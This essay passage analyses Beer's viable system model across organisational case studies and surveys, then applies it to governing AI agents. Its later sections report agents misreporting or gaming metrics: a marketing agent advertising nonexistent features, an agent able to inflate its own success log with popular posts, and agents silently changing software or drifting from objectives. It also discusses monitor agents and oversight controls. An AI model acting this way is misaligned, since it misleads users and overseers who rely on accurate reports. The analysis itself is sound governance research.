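Suma also rejected the reporting system. The reformers had proposed daily performance indicators, with software that used the same kind of forecasting as Chile's monitoring system. They tested the indicators in the manufacturing department, measuring productivity, machine use, waste and happiness. The calculations took only a few minutes a day, but other members thought the system was too difficult, and at the time they had no interest in making departments accountable.

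Suma's experience complicates the idea that organisations build reporting systems and leave out review. The governments of Chile and Uruguay improved their reporting but not their means of reconsidering policy, whereas Suma did the opposite. None of the three acquired a working intelligence function. A simpler explanation is that people build whatever relieves a problem they already feel. Suma's members sat through a bad meeting every Wednesday, but the lack of research caused nobody obvious trouble. Owners of an agent that runs smoothly but serves no purpose likewise feel no problem that would prompt them to review its objectives.

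### Did Suma need an intelligence function?

Schwaninger (2006), who supports Beer's model, argues in *Design for viable organizations* that it specifies the necessary and sufficient conditions for an organisation to be viable, and that a set of case studies corroborates this. A single organisation that stayed viable without one of the model's functions would refute the claim.

Suma looks like such an organisation. Walker found the intelligence function almost absent in 1986 and still saw a "desperate need" for it in 1991. Over those years Suma performed well financially and seemed to be surviving a recession. Its range then expanded from about 3,000 products in 1991 to about 7,000 in 1998, and its exports were growing.

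A supporter of the model could argue that people at Suma were doing the work of an intelligence function under other names. Somebody must have noticed the demand for environmentally friendly goods, because Suma began to sell more of them, and the marketing department had recognised the need for a long-term strategy. This is plausible, but it weakens the diagnosis, because Suma would then have lacked a committee rather than the function itself. If the function really was missing, Suma managed without it for at least five years, though one case history can't rule out luck or damage that had yet to appear.

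Suma's customer base also changed, apparently without anyone planning it. The business started with the support of five cooperative shops, and by 1980 the region had about 60. Their share of turnover later shrank steadily as Suma came to serve around 2,500 customers. Walker records no decision to move away from them. The change could have happened one order at a time, with no review of whom Suma existed to serve.

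Walker considers the project a success overall. He thinks the old structure couldn't have coped with Suma's growth and that the only alternative to the reforms was elected managers, which would have ended the self-management that members valued. He also accepts that the reforms weren't the only influence on Suma over those years. No one compared Suma with a similar cooperative that grew without using the model, and Walker was judging reforms he had helped to make. His account is still more credible than most because he lists what failed.

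### Auditing communication in Colombia

The largest public project after Chile took place at Colombia's National Audit Office from 1995 to 1998. According to Espejo, Angela Espinosa, a Colombian colleague, initiated it. The aim was to build trust between public bodies and reduce corruption and waste.

Espejo and Reyes (2011), in *Organizational Systems*, explain that the Chilean project had made Beer's approach seem "bold but too optimistic". Creating effective relationships between policymakers and everyone else had proved much harder than building information systems, so the work in Colombia concentrated on relationships. Espejo, Bula and Zarama (2001), in *Auditing as the dissolution of corruption*, argue that inspections and information are not enough to control an organisation, and that it also has to control itself, which requires good communication among its people.

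They called the new approach second-order auditing. As an invented example, suppose a public hospital pays twice for the same drugs. A conventional auditor finds the second payment and asks the hospital to recover the money. A second-order auditor also asks why the staff who order drugs and the staff who pay for them never compare records, and whether the hospital could have found the mistake itself. In Beer's terms, the conventional auditor works through the audit channel (System 3*), while the second-order auditor checks whether the hospital's own functions work.

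Neither auditor asks whether the hospital should offer the treatment. Second-order auditing could still help with AI agents if the auditors' task included checking whether each team had a way to question its agents' objectives. That check would be needed because a hospital with excellent communication can still spend its money on the wrong treatment.

The project team supported the auditors for four years, and people using the same method diagnosed hundreds of organisations. The Universidad de los Andes set up a postgraduate programme to train more auditors. In their summary of the work, Espejo and Reyes mention no public body that changed or dropped an objective because of it. They concluded that changing organisational structures was "a tall order", and wrote in 2010, twelve years after the project, that a fair assessment of its impact might take several years.

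*Observations on the development of cybernetic ideas in Colombia* (Bula, 2004) is similarly cautious. Bula, who had worked on the audit office project, calls his reports on three Colombian projects "accounts of failure and success" and says the complexity of social processes makes it hard to tell what caused what. This leaves no way to tell whether the audit office project was worth its cost. The number of auditors trained and organisations diagnosed measures how much work people did, much as the number of closed tickets measures how much work a support agent did.

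Corruption remained a concern in Colombia long afterwards. In a later report that discusses the same audit office, the OECD cited evidence from 2020 that people doubted whether reporting corruption would lead to strong remedial action. Many other things affected Colombian government in the intervening 22 years, so this doesn't prove the project failed, but it does mean nobody can cite a lasting recovery of trust as evidence that it succeeded.

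### Why the company cases settle so little

Supporters have applied the model to many companies, but the published cases often contain more about the method than about what happened to the business. In the 1980s Espejo studied P.M. Manufacturers, a small British firm, and used the work to develop his procedure for applying the model. He later described how the case had clarified that procedure, but did not say whether the company had benefited.

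Another company case, *Seeing a case study through a cybernetic epistemological lens* (Espejo, 2011), helps explain why reforms stall. Drawing on interviews and shared reflections with a key person in the firm, Espejo concludes that new purposes and policies need effective working relationships to put them into practice, and that long-established relationships are hard to change. Suma's old committees, for example, kept their powers after 25 of 29 members had voted for a different system. Similarly, the owners of AI agents may go on making the decisions as before, even after a review of the agents is approved.

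Beckford's doctoral thesis (1993) is unusual because it sets out to report successes, failures and problems the model did not help with. Beckford had spent six years as an internal consultant at a large financial institution. He applied the model to a car dealership, two other companies, a university class and himself. This range of uses adds to the concern that the model may be too loose to test.

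Consultants have much more experience with the model than these few cases cover. *Five experiences with the viable system model* (Pfiffner, 2010) draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects over seven years, mostly in German-speaking countries. Pfiffner reports that most managers learned the model quickly and found it reliable for diagnosing and designing organisations. Their confidence is a reason to try the model, but it doesn't show that their decisions improved, and Pfiffner calls for more testing.

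A deeper problem is what should count as success. *The viable system model as a framework to guide organisational adaptive response* (Cardoso-Castro, 2019) defends the model with a thought experiment about an eco-village, but lists two criticisms of systems approaches to management: they seem to accept survival as an organisation's main aim, and they have no adequate way to measure success. The first criticism matters more here, because a method for helping an organisation survive doesn't provide a way to review its objectives.

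### What hindsight can show about the 2008 crisis

Some writers have used Beer's ideas to explain events in organisations that never adopted his model. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies interprets the 2008 financial crisis as a failure of decision-making systems in which it was hard to find anyone who had chosen the result. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so that the people affected can't reach anyone able to change it. A company creates one if its AI support agent refuses a refund and no employee has permission to overrule it.

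This kind of diagnosis can identify a mechanism, suggest where else to look for it, and correct the assumption that a disaster must have had a villain. But it can't show how often the same weakness leads to disaster, because it starts from a disaster and so leaves out the organisations that had the weakness and came to no harm.

Suppose that 80 of 100 banks have a weak intelligence function and the other 20 have a strong one. A crisis destroys 8 of the banks with a weak function and 2 of those with a strong one. The failure rate is 10 per cent in both groups, so the weakness makes no difference. But an investigator who studies only the ten failures will find the weakness in eight of them, and it will look like the cause.

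Knowing the outcome can also affect how an investigator classifies each bank. If a bank's planners warned about house prices and the directors ignored them, an investigator might call the intelligence function strong, or might call it weak because the planners persuaded no one. An investigator who knows that the bank collapsed will be more tempted to call it weak.

Studying a successful organisation raises the same difficulty. In 1991 Walker visited Mondragon, a group of 173 cooperatives in Spain, partly to see whether the model could explain their success. He found that they had often adopted arrangements like those he had proposed for Suma, presumably by a different route. But he had chosen Mondragon because it was successful, and less successful groups might have had similar arrangements.

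One of Mondragon's practices is relevant to how an organisation drops an objective. When a cooperative lost jobs, the group found work for its members in other cooperatives, and by 1991 it had made nobody redundant. People who expect to keep an income have less reason to defend a product that has stopped being useful. But profitable cooperatives also covered the losses of others, which could have kept a failing product going for longer.

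A forecast is better evidence than either kind of hindsight. Walker's warning in 1991 that Suma urgently needed an intelligence function was close to a forecast, but Suma more than doubled its product range in the next seven years. The warning wasn't exactly wrong, because he didn't say when the lack of an intelligence function would cause harm. Reviewers who think an agent's objective has failed could avoid this ambiguity by writing down what they expect to happen, and when, if nobody changes the objective.

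### How Intel left memory chips

Intel began in 1968 as a maker of memory chips and still saw itself as a memory company in the early 1980s, when Japanese competitors were driving prices down. In *Fading Memories* (1994), the management scholar Robert Burgelman studied Intel's exit from the main part of that business. He found that production had moved towards microprocessors well before top managers changed the official strategy.

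The cause was Intel's rule for allocating factory capacity, which favoured the products with the highest margin per silicon wafer, the disc from which a factory cuts its chips. In an invented example, memory chips earn $2,000 a wafer and microprocessors $1,500, so the factory gives priority to memory. If competition then cuts the margin on memory to $500, the factory follows the same rule, gives priority to microprocessors and gains $1,000 on every wafer it switches. Middle managers can make that change week by week without anyone deciding what kind of company Intel should be.

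Top managers took longer to accept the move out of memory chips. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, recalled asking Gordon Moore, the chief executive, in 1985 what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memory chips. The two had to imagine being outsiders before they could agree to a change their own factories had largely made.

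The Intel case suggests that a change of purpose does not have to start with an intelligence function and pass through a policy function. A policy function can delay a necessary change when it protects the organisation's identity. At Intel, people following a local rule responded to the market sooner than those responsible for strategy. If the strategists had controlled every wafer, they might have protected the memory business for longer, because it was part of how they saw the company.

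Intel still needed a policy function, though. Someone had chosen to rank products by margin instead of market share or loyalty to old customers, and that choice was itself a policy. The rule started the move out of memory without a separate policy function, but it applied only to factory capacity. Intel kept spending heavily on memory research until its top managers decided to leave the business, and only they could end that commitment and tell customers.

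The rule worked because the margin on a wafer was close to what Intel wanted and because Intel's products competed for the same wafers. AI agents may also compete for a budget, but their metrics are often much less reliable. A rule that gave the most work to whichever agent saved the most money would send more tickets to the support agent that drives customers away. It could also give too little work to a new agent whose benefits take a year to appear. Intel's own rule might have harmed a product whose margins were only temporarily low. Burgelman studied a company that went on to prosper, and firms that followed similar rules into worse businesses are less likely to be studied.

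## Do surveys show that these functions help organisations survive?

Surveys give some support to Beer's model, but none shows that its functions help an organisation survive. In the largest survey, managers who reported a stronger intelligence function (System 4) and policy function (System 5) also reported a healthier culture at work. All of them came from organisations that still existed, so the survey could not compare these with organisations that had failed. The smaller tests mostly support System 4 but leave the value of System 5 uncertain.

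### What would refute the model?

Beer wrote that any organisation able to keep its own identity has five "necessary and sufficient" subsystems. The Suma cooperative may show that not all five are necessary. If the five together are sufficient, no organisation that has them all can fail. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, call the claim of sufficiency very bold, because theories of organisation generally offer only necessary conditions.

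Beer attached conditions to the claim that the five functions are sufficient for survival. He argued that when a person dies in a box without air, nobody concludes that our idea of a living body was wrong. He had also known businesses fail after losing one man who brought in 85 per cent of sales. A critic could count such a business as a counterexample if all five functions were working. Beer answered that the analyst has to specify in advance which parts the business can't replace. That is reasonable, but after a failure anyone can find something essential that was missing.

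Surveys test whether organisations with more of a function do better on average, which is a weaker claim than that they need it to survive. Every dental practice has running water, so the water supply wouldn't predict which practices do best, although none could work without it. A survey could likewise find no effect for a necessary function, or a strong effect for one that organisations can survive without.

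### The survey of Austrian managers

Schwaninger and Scheef handed out their questionnaire at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria. They collected 349 complete responses and judged 261 good enough to use. Most came from senior managers, including chief executives and owners. About 69 per cent of the organisations had at least 50 people, compared with 2.1 per cent of Austrian firms.

Forty questions covered the functions. For System 4, managers rated, among other things, whether the organisation systematically examined its future and changed its strategy as a result. For System 5, they rated whether it had clear principles, whether everyone followed them and whether it regularly revised them.

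Schwaninger and Scheef had no direct measure of viability, so they used organisational culture as a substitute. Each manager rated the organisation on 11 scales between opposites such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, or modest and arrogant. The researchers chose these pairs because earlier writers had linked such traits to long-lived organisations.

They then used regression to estimate how the culture score changes with each function when the other functions, the organisation's size and its age stay the same.

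| Function | All organisations (261) | 50 or more people (181) | Fewer than 50 people (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (System 1) | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| Coordination (System 2) | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| Internal control (System 3) | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| Intelligence (System 4) | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| Policy (System 5) | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

In the full sample, the four positive results are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, but the negative result for System 3 is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among small organisations, the result for System 4 is not significant. The regression accounts for a little under half of the variation in culture scores (R² = 0.485).

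The individual effects are modest. Schwaninger and Scheef describe the coefficients as standardised. If so, an organisation one standard deviation higher on System 4 would score 0.131 standard deviations higher on culture, which would move it from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. The same difference on System 5 would move it to about the 59th. But the regression has a constant of about 2, and a fully standardised regression would not have a constant. If the researchers standardised only the functions, the figures become the 57th and 63rd percentiles.

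They also tested whether uneven functions harm an organisation. Beer held that Systems 3 and 4 need equal variety, so an organisation should suffer if one is stronger than the other. The spread between an organisation's five scores made no significant difference to its culture. This result does not support Beer's axiom, but the test was indirect because the spread combines the gap between Systems 3 and 4 with the gaps between the other systems.

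### Problems with the design

The same manager rated both the functions and the culture. Someone who likes the organisation may rate everything highly, and someone about to resign may rate everything low. If half of the variation in each rating came from the manager's general opinion of the organisation, the two ratings would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the functions had no effect on culture. In the survey, the correlations between the functions and culture ranged from 0.37 to 0.5. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge the problem and recommend using different informants in future.

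Some of the questions also overlap. A manager who has just reported that the organisation adapts its strategy to what it learns is likely to call its culture adaptive and learning. Part of the link between System 4 and culture may therefore arise because the survey asks nearly the same thing twice. Even if the link is real, culture could be strengthening System 4 rather than the reverse, since people in an open culture may find it easier to discuss the future.

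The questionnaire included three financial measures: growth, growth compared with the industry, and the change in the share of capital that the owners had put in. The results were inconclusive. Schwaninger and Scheef attributed this to the measures' focus on past years and did not pursue them. Their explanation is reasonable, because today's planning can't have caused last year's growth. Still, the outcomes that depended least on a manager's impressions gave the model no clear support.

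Nobody at the congress represented a company that had collapsed, which could have made the functions look either more or less valuable than they are. For example, if most companies with poor intelligence functions collapse, the few that survive may have unusual strengths that also keep their culture healthy. A survey of survivors would then underestimate the function's value.

The statistical evidence for five separate functions is mixed. Schwaninger and Scheef tested whether the answers fell into the five groups that the model predicts. Five groups fitted better than four or fewer, but the researchers had to merge the audit channel (System 3*) with internal control because they could not separate the two. The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, was 0.80, which they called acceptable. *Quantitative analysis of viable systems model on software projects* (Puche Regaliza, 2015) gives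 the usual threshold as 0.9. Another measure, which tracks the average error, was within its usual limit.

Schwaninger and Scheef also report how many organisations had four, three, two, one or no strongly developed functions, but these counts add up to 353, more than the 261 usable questionnaires and even the 349 complete ones. The average they report, 0.61 strong functions per organisation, matches a total of 353, so these figures evidently describe a different set of responses from the one used in the regression.

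According to the same list, 212 organisations had no strong function. The average score for internal control was only 1.40 on what the paper describes as a five-point scale, although most of these organisations were large enough to need regular accounts and targets. The paper does not state which end of the scale was strong, so a 1 may have stood for the strongest answer, in which case the 212 organisations had no weak functions. Yes-or-no questions may also have lowered the average. The signs in the regression would be the same whichever way the scale ran, provided that the culture scale ran in the same direction.

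### Why did internal control seem to do harm?

Beer's model treats internal control as essential, so a negative coefficient for System 3 fits the model poorly. Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that companies now manage their operations through teams, networks and virtual structures that the survey questions did not capture. But they also rule out faulty questions because they derived them carefully from the theory, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the questions missed these structures.

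If the questions had missed internal control altogether, the answers should have had little connection with culture. In fact, the correlation between the two was about 0.4, the same as for System 4. The sign turned negative only when the regression held the other functions constant. System 3 overlaps heavily with them, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 for Systems 2, 4 and 5. Holding System 5 constant would by itself cut the figure for System 3 from 0.4 to

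(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.21,

where 0.48 is the correlation between System 5 and culture. The other functions account for the rest of the fall. When functions overlap this much, small differences in the answers can decide which of them gets the credit, and that applies to System 4 as well.

The effect also appeared only in small organisations, and the coefficient was practically zero among those with 50 or more people. New structures could explain this if small firms rely on them more, but the survey has no measure of structure that could test that explanation. It is equally possible that formal targets and reports hinder work when 20 people share an office. The survey covered only 80 small organisations, so neither explanation is secure.

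### Start-ups, knowledge groups and software projects

Two earlier theses had tried to test the model quantitatively. One was Crisan Tran's 2006 thesis, a survey of start-ups that she also reports in *Assessing the Viable System Model* (2008). Not every function had the predicted effect, but System 4 had the strongest positive effect. Schwaninger and Scheef add that she obtained 104 completed questionnaires and that the founders had severe difficulty telling Systems 3, 4 and 5 apart. This weakens the System 4 result, which depends on separating those three. The result also differs from that of the Austrian survey, in which System 4 had no significant effect among small organisations, although small firms are not necessarily young.

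In a 2005 thesis, Frost studied communities of practice, which are groups of employees who share knowledge about a subject, at the engineering company Siemens. According to Schwaninger and Scheef, Frost found a strong correlation between the model's components and the groups' long-term existence. Long-term existence is closer to survival than culture is, but such a group can disappear because its members lose interest or finish what they wanted to learn, and it doesn't have to cover its own costs. Schwaninger and Scheef describe the evidence from both theses as limited, mainly because data were scarce.

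Puche Regaliza used a more concrete outcome, which was how each company's latest completed project did on deadline, cost and quality. The study related this outcome to the five functions in that project, using an interview of about 75 minutes at each of 40 software companies in the Spanish region of Castilla y León. System 4 had the largest positive coefficient, 1.14. System 5 had the largest negative one, −0.81, but it was not significant. System 4's t-value of 1.82 passed the study's threshold of 1.645 but would have missed the stricter and more common one of 1.96.

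Forty projects are too few for such a complicated model, and Puche Regaliza warns that the estimation method is reliable only with large samples. In most of the projects the same people did the work of Systems 3, 4 and 5, so the effects of the three systems were again hard to separate. The study also measured outcomes by deadlines, costs and quality, which show how well a team delivered what it had set out to build but not whether that was the right objective. A team that stopped halfway because nobody needed the software would not have appeared in the study.

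### A test against crises

In a 2017 thesis, *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis*, Michael Pfiffner (not the consultant of the same surname who reported on more than 100 projects) studied slow crises that threaten an organisation's existence. Pfiffner used a questionnaire to assess 135 institutions against the model's conditions and found a strong, significant link between failing to meet those conditions and being in crisis.

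Patrick Hoverstadt (2018), who wrote a book on applying the model, gives the correlation as −0.78 and the sample as 137. He describes this as predicting crises with almost 80 per cent accuracy. The correlation happens to be close to the success rate here, although they are different measures. If both measures in the survey follow bell curves, someone using the model to guess which organisations fall in the worse half for crises will be right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

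That would be impressive for a forecast, but to make one, researchers would have to assess the organisations before the crises happened. A crisis can damage the functions, for example when a company short of cash closes its research department and its directors spend their time calming creditors. Pfiffner's statistical method can't rule out this reverse effect, because the researcher chooses the direction of the causal link beforehand and the method estimates only its strength.

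Later work has added little new measurement. *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) draws on case studies and a large survey to conclude that "high confidence" in the model is justified. Lechler, Lehner and colleagues (2022), in *The project-oriented organisation through the lens of viable systems*, rely on Schwaninger and Scheef for much of their account and offer propositions for others to test. Fathi, Birami and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of the Viable System Model*, selected 21 studies from 768 database records and still found "limited empirical validation". They called for research that follows organisations over time.

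In July 2026 Carola Ritzinger-Roll presented one such project, an ongoing study of a mid-sized machine builder that has used parts of the model since 2016. The minutes from GWS (2026), a German society for management cybernetics, describe 15 measures, some of which go back to 2003. Over that time the company took on fewer but longer orders, and its revenue grew. The data cover years before and after the company adopted the model, which is an advantage over a single survey. But software changes broke some of the data series, and there is no similar company for comparison. According to the minutes, the participants left open how to clearly prove the effect of individual measures.

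### Where are the failures?

Schwaninger and Scheef write that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a report of a failed application of the model. They overlook some candid accounts, such as Beckford's thesis and Bula's reports from Colombia, but published failures are certainly rare. They also note that many people who published success stories wanted to convince others that the model was useful.

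A record without failures is too good to be a fair sample. Suppose only one application in ten fails, which would be excellent for any method of reorganisation. The chance that 50 applications picked at random would include no failures is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. A much more likely explanation is that people write up the successes. Consultants have little reason to publicise a project that went wrong, and their clients may not let them.

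This kind of selection can hide almost any failure rate. If consultants complete 100 projects, 30 succeed and they publish a third of the successes, readers will see ten successes and no failures. Readers would see the same if 70 projects had succeeded and the consultants had published one in seven of those. A systematic review can't correct this, because it can only include projects that somebody wrote about.

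Beer proposed a small team of organisational pathologists, ready to rush to any organisation that seemed about to die. They would first try to save it and, if that failed, carry out a post-mortem before the people involved could rewrite its history, which he had seen happen with "breathtaking speed". Such a team would have supplied evidence about dead organisations, which the surveys lack, though hindsight could still have misled its members.

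### Is the model too general to be wrong?

Another explanation for the lack of failures is that the model fits anything. Schwaninger and Scheef attribute this objection to Amey (1986) and set it aside because it is a logical argument and their study was empirical. But the objection still matters when interpreting any survey, because a result supports the model only if a different result could have counted against it.

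Beer's model also describes what an organisation's structure should achieve but not how to design one. *Cybernetically sound organizational structures II* (Achterbergh and Vriens, 2011) therefore combines it with a separate design theory by de Sitter. Because the model doesn't specify a design, its supporters can blame the design when a reorganisation fails and keep the model.

Beer considered generality a strength of the model. He reported that the biologist Richard Foss had mapped it onto cells, annual plants and honeybee colonies, and that it held for all of them. He also compared his approach with the theory of gravitation, which is not weakened by applying to every falling apple.

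Beer's comparison with gravitation supports his case less than he intended. Newton's theory is extremely general, but it also predicts where each planet will be on a given night, so astronomers could discover that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit, an exception Beer himself mentions. Mapping the model onto a beehive gives no comparable prediction, though it does show that a skilled observer can find five functions there.

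The questionnaires are a better reply to the objection. Crisan Tran and the researchers who followed her fixed their questions in advance, so their results could contradict the model. She presents her study partly as a response to the charge that the model is too abstract. The Austrian survey's results did contradict the model on System 3. Schwaninger and Scheef rejected that hypothesis, attributed the result to new forms of management and concluded that the study "strongly corroborates" the model. They may be right about System 3, but they don't specify what result would have led them to give up the model. The objection stands until the model's supporters specify such a result.

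### The evidence on Systems 4 and 5

System 4 has the more consistent record. Its effect was positive among start-ups, Spanish software projects and Austrian organisations, although each survey measured a different outcome and two of the samples were small. It is reasonable to expect that organisations that study their surroundings tend to do better, but the surveys do not establish that adding a planning department would improve a company.

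System 5 had the strongest link with culture in Austria, but its coefficient was negative in the software projects. The Austrian result is also the most vulnerable to overlap between survey questions, since managers who report that everyone follows the organisation's principles will probably call its culture moral and coherent.

None of the surveys was designed to measure survival. Suppose that 10 per cent of organisations with a strong intelligence function fail within five years, against 15 per cent of those with a weak one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow nearly 700 organisations in each group for five years.

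In the Austrian questionnaire, the two questions closest to the review of objectives were whether the organisation changes its strategy after checking its future and whether it regularly revises its principles. Schwaninger and Scheef averaged the answers with those to the other questions about Systems 4 and 5, so the published results don't show whether organisations that reconsider their aims do any better. They also included few questions about how the functions work together, although in Beer's model a change of purpose comes from the argument between Systems 3 and 4. Their findings concern managers' habits, so at most they apply to the people who decide what a company's AI agents are for.

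## What has been tried with AI agents, and does the model fit them?

One developer has redesigned a group of AI agents around the viable system model, another has used it to explain existing agents, and a framework for large companies uses parts of it. None of the three projects reports that anyone changed or dropped an agent's objective as a result. Official guidance on agents concentrates on permissions, testing and incidents, and mostly addresses an agent's purpose before it is deployed. The model seems to fit an organisation that runs agents better than it fits the agents themselves. An organisation that replaces employees with agents also loses their complaints about absurd targets, and the model doesn't provide a substitute.

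### What official guidance checks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by the Gradient Institute team that invented the retailer whose stock and cash agents conflict. The team published it for the Australian government in August 2026. It starts with the case in which one organisation runs every agent, and lists controls that the organisation could use, including logs, separate identities for agents, narrow permissions and limits on how much each human reviewer has to check. The organisation chooses among these controls, so the list doesn't require anyone to review an objective.

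One of the controls comes close, because it checks that each agent in a group did its part and also compares the group's final output with the user's original task. At the company with the support agent, this would mean checking whether closed tickets had solved customers' problems, which might have exposed the harm. It wouldn't help the dental practice, because the reminder agent there does exactly what the partners asked.

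Reid and colleagues also define evaluation as establishing whether agents are fit for purpose, both at deployment and throughout their use. The controls they list for evaluation are technical tests, such as starting with a few agents in an isolated environment or deliberately breaking a connection to see whether the system recovers. These tests measure agents against a purpose that someone has already chosen, though an organisation could take the definition as a reason to re-examine that purpose.

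The same list includes ways to stop an objective from changing. When agents adapt to each other, they can gradually shift the meaning of a task away from what its owner intended. Reid and colleagues treat this as a failure and suggest keeping the meaning of key terms in the instructions constant. This is sensible because agents shouldn't redefine their own jobs without anyone noticing. But it also preserves outdated objectives, so someone outside the group of agents has to be able to change them.

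Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) raises the question of purpose earlier. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits before developing or deploying it, which requires someone to explain what good the agent will do. The detailed factors that follow all concern risk, such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

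IMDA treats its steps as a cycle and gives the example of returning to the first step when monitoring finds an anomaly. But an agent with an outdated objective may never produce an anomaly, as with the reminder agent, which would go on confirming appointments as normal.

One of the framework's case histories describes a careful assessment that doesn't cover the agent's objective. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. It first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles the safest 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30 per cent and doesn't handle the rest. Dayos could have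 scored every type of request correctly without asking whether its staff should need password resets at all. If a different login system would remove most of those resets, the agent has the wrong objective, even if it does every reset correctly.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is stricter because an organisation has to meet its requirements to be certified. Top managers must review their AI management system at planned intervals, taking account of changes inside and outside the organisation. They must also set objectives for AI, monitor them and update them as appropriate. Of the three, this standard comes closest to requiring a review of objectives, but its requirements cover the management system and the organisation's own aims for AI, such as treating applicants fairly. A company with 1,000 agents could include each agent's objective in these reviews, but it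 could also meet the requirements without discussing any of them individually.

Companies may find it easier to schedule checks of an agent's performance than of its purpose. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, November 2026) reports the views of seven IT leaders, who also named business value among the challenges for 2027. A new model is a clear signal to run a test, but the dental practice had no such signal when its standby list made reminders unnecessary.

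### Beer's functions in two sets of agents

The software developer Tim Kellogg recognised Beer's functions in an agent he had already built. His *Viable Systems* describes two agents that were running when he wrote it. Strix wakes every two hours to work without him and runs experiments on other language models at night. Lumen writes software at his workplace.

In *Your AI Agents Need an Org Chart*, Philipp Enderle, a former management consultant who runs a one-person healthcare software company, describes starting three agents for coding, server operations and marketing. Within a week, the marketing agent had advertised two features that didn't exist. The coding agent had also changed the login software without telling the operations agent, which treated the change as a fault and sent Enderle an alert at two in the morning. Enderle then turned to the viable system model and redesigned the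 arrangement as a configuration file, a text file that software can read.

| Function | Strix and Lumen | Enderle's redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Using tools, such as running code | Three specialist agents |
| Coordination | Version control for memory, a lock in Strix and a work queue in Lumen | Rules, such as checking that a feature exists before advertising it |
| Internal control | Spending limits, project files and a list of the top three priorities | Weekly reports, with 60 per cent of resources for development and 20 per cent for each other agent |
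| Audit channel | A log of everything the agent has done | Direct checks of software tests, website claims and leaks of patient data |
| Intelligence | Tools that bring in outside information | Lists of competitors, technologies and regulations to watch |
| Policy | Editable memory that holds an identity and values | A written purpose and values, with some decisions reserved for a person |
| Alarm channel | In Strix, a log of successes and a check for unwanted behaviour | Failed audits go straight to a person |

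The event log works much like the audit channel, though Kellogg doesn't discuss that channel by name. He uses the log to compare the values stated in an agent's memory with what the agent has done, which applies Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does.

He reports that both agents can work on very hard problems for days, and that Lumen became useful and autonomous only after he gave it a set of values. These are his impressions, and he gives no measurements to support them. He was also developing other parts of the agents, so the values may not fully explain the improvement.

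Strix and Lumen are unusual because each agent can edit its own policy function. Kellogg writes a first version of the agent's identity and values, explains what he wants, and then lets the agent revise its own memory. An objective could change this way without anyone deciding that it should. This makes Strix and Lumen the projects most capable of changing an objective, but Kellogg doesn't describe either agent dropping one.

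He also suspects that the underlying model limits how much an agent's identity can change. In his view, a model has a limited number of stable patterns of behaviour, and the text in its memory only selects one of them. If he is right, an agent could return to its old behaviour after its owner rewrites its objective. The idea needs testing before anyone relies on it, and owners could easily do this by comparing an agent's logs from before and after a change.

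### Why the alarm signals gave trouble

Kellogg had difficulty building alarm signals in Strix and hadn't tried in Lumen. His main attempt was a log of "wins", which he calls synthetic dopamine. Strix adds an entry when something goes well, and the software copies the last seven days of entries into its memory.

Kellogg doesn't explain the difficulty, but the design has some obvious weaknesses. Strix decides what counts as a win, and it includes reactions to its posts on the social network Bluesky. It can therefore add wins to the log by writing more popular posts, whether or not its research gets better. The log also records only wins. Kellogg treats a shortage of them as a sign that Strix is going in a bad direction, but a week without any could equally mean that a useful experiment is taking a long time.

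Strix does get one negative signal. After each message it sends, a second agent checks for unwanted behaviour, such as asking idle questions to prolong a conversation, and sends Strix a note if it finds any. Kellogg, who decides Strix's purpose, isn't sent the note and might never see it. These notes could correct a bad habit, but they are a poor way to discover that the research is no longer worthwhile.

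### What Enderle's redesign leaves out

Enderle judged that the original three agents had operations and none of the other functions, which is probably too harsh. The founder knew what the company was for and responded to its alerts, much as the five members of the wholefood cooperative Hebden Water Milling shared the work of every function. But the agents had no written version of what the founder knew.

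Most of the new configuration deals with coordination and audit, where the trouble had been. Requiring the marketing agent to check every feature with the development agent could have prevented the false advertising.

The intelligence function is the weakest part. Each coordination rule has a trigger and an action, but the intelligence section only lists things to watch, without specifying who receives a finding or what they should do with it. The list of decisions reserved for a person also omits changes to an agent's purpose. If a competitor started giving similar software away, the marketing agent's purpose would still be to get the first customers, and no rule would require Enderle to reconsider it.

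Enderle was still building ViableOS, the tool meant to put such configurations into operation, and had no results to report. The case supports using the model as a checklist for finding missing rules, but it is unknown whether the finished design would work better than a few simple rules about publishing and deployment.

### A control framework with a fixed objective

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) divides the governance of agents into four layers. It applies control theory to single agents, the theory of complex systems to groups, cybernetics to the people who supervise agents, and engineering operations to large fleets. It takes two devices from Beer: an alarm that skips the hierarchy and reaches a responsible executive, and recursion, which gives each team a full set of oversight arrangements for its own agents.

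They describe a single agent with two equations:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ) and *u*ₜ = *π*(*x̂*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

The state of the task at the next step, *x*ₜ₊₁, depends on its present state, the agent's action *u*ₜ and any disturbance *w*ₜ. The agent chooses its action from an estimate of the state, *x̂*ₜ, and the setpoint, *r*ₜ, which comes from the task specification. Neither equation updates the setpoint, just as Argyris's thermostat doesn't change its own setting of 68 degrees. Telukunta and colleagues explain in detail how to hold an agent to its setpoint, but they include no step for reviewing it.

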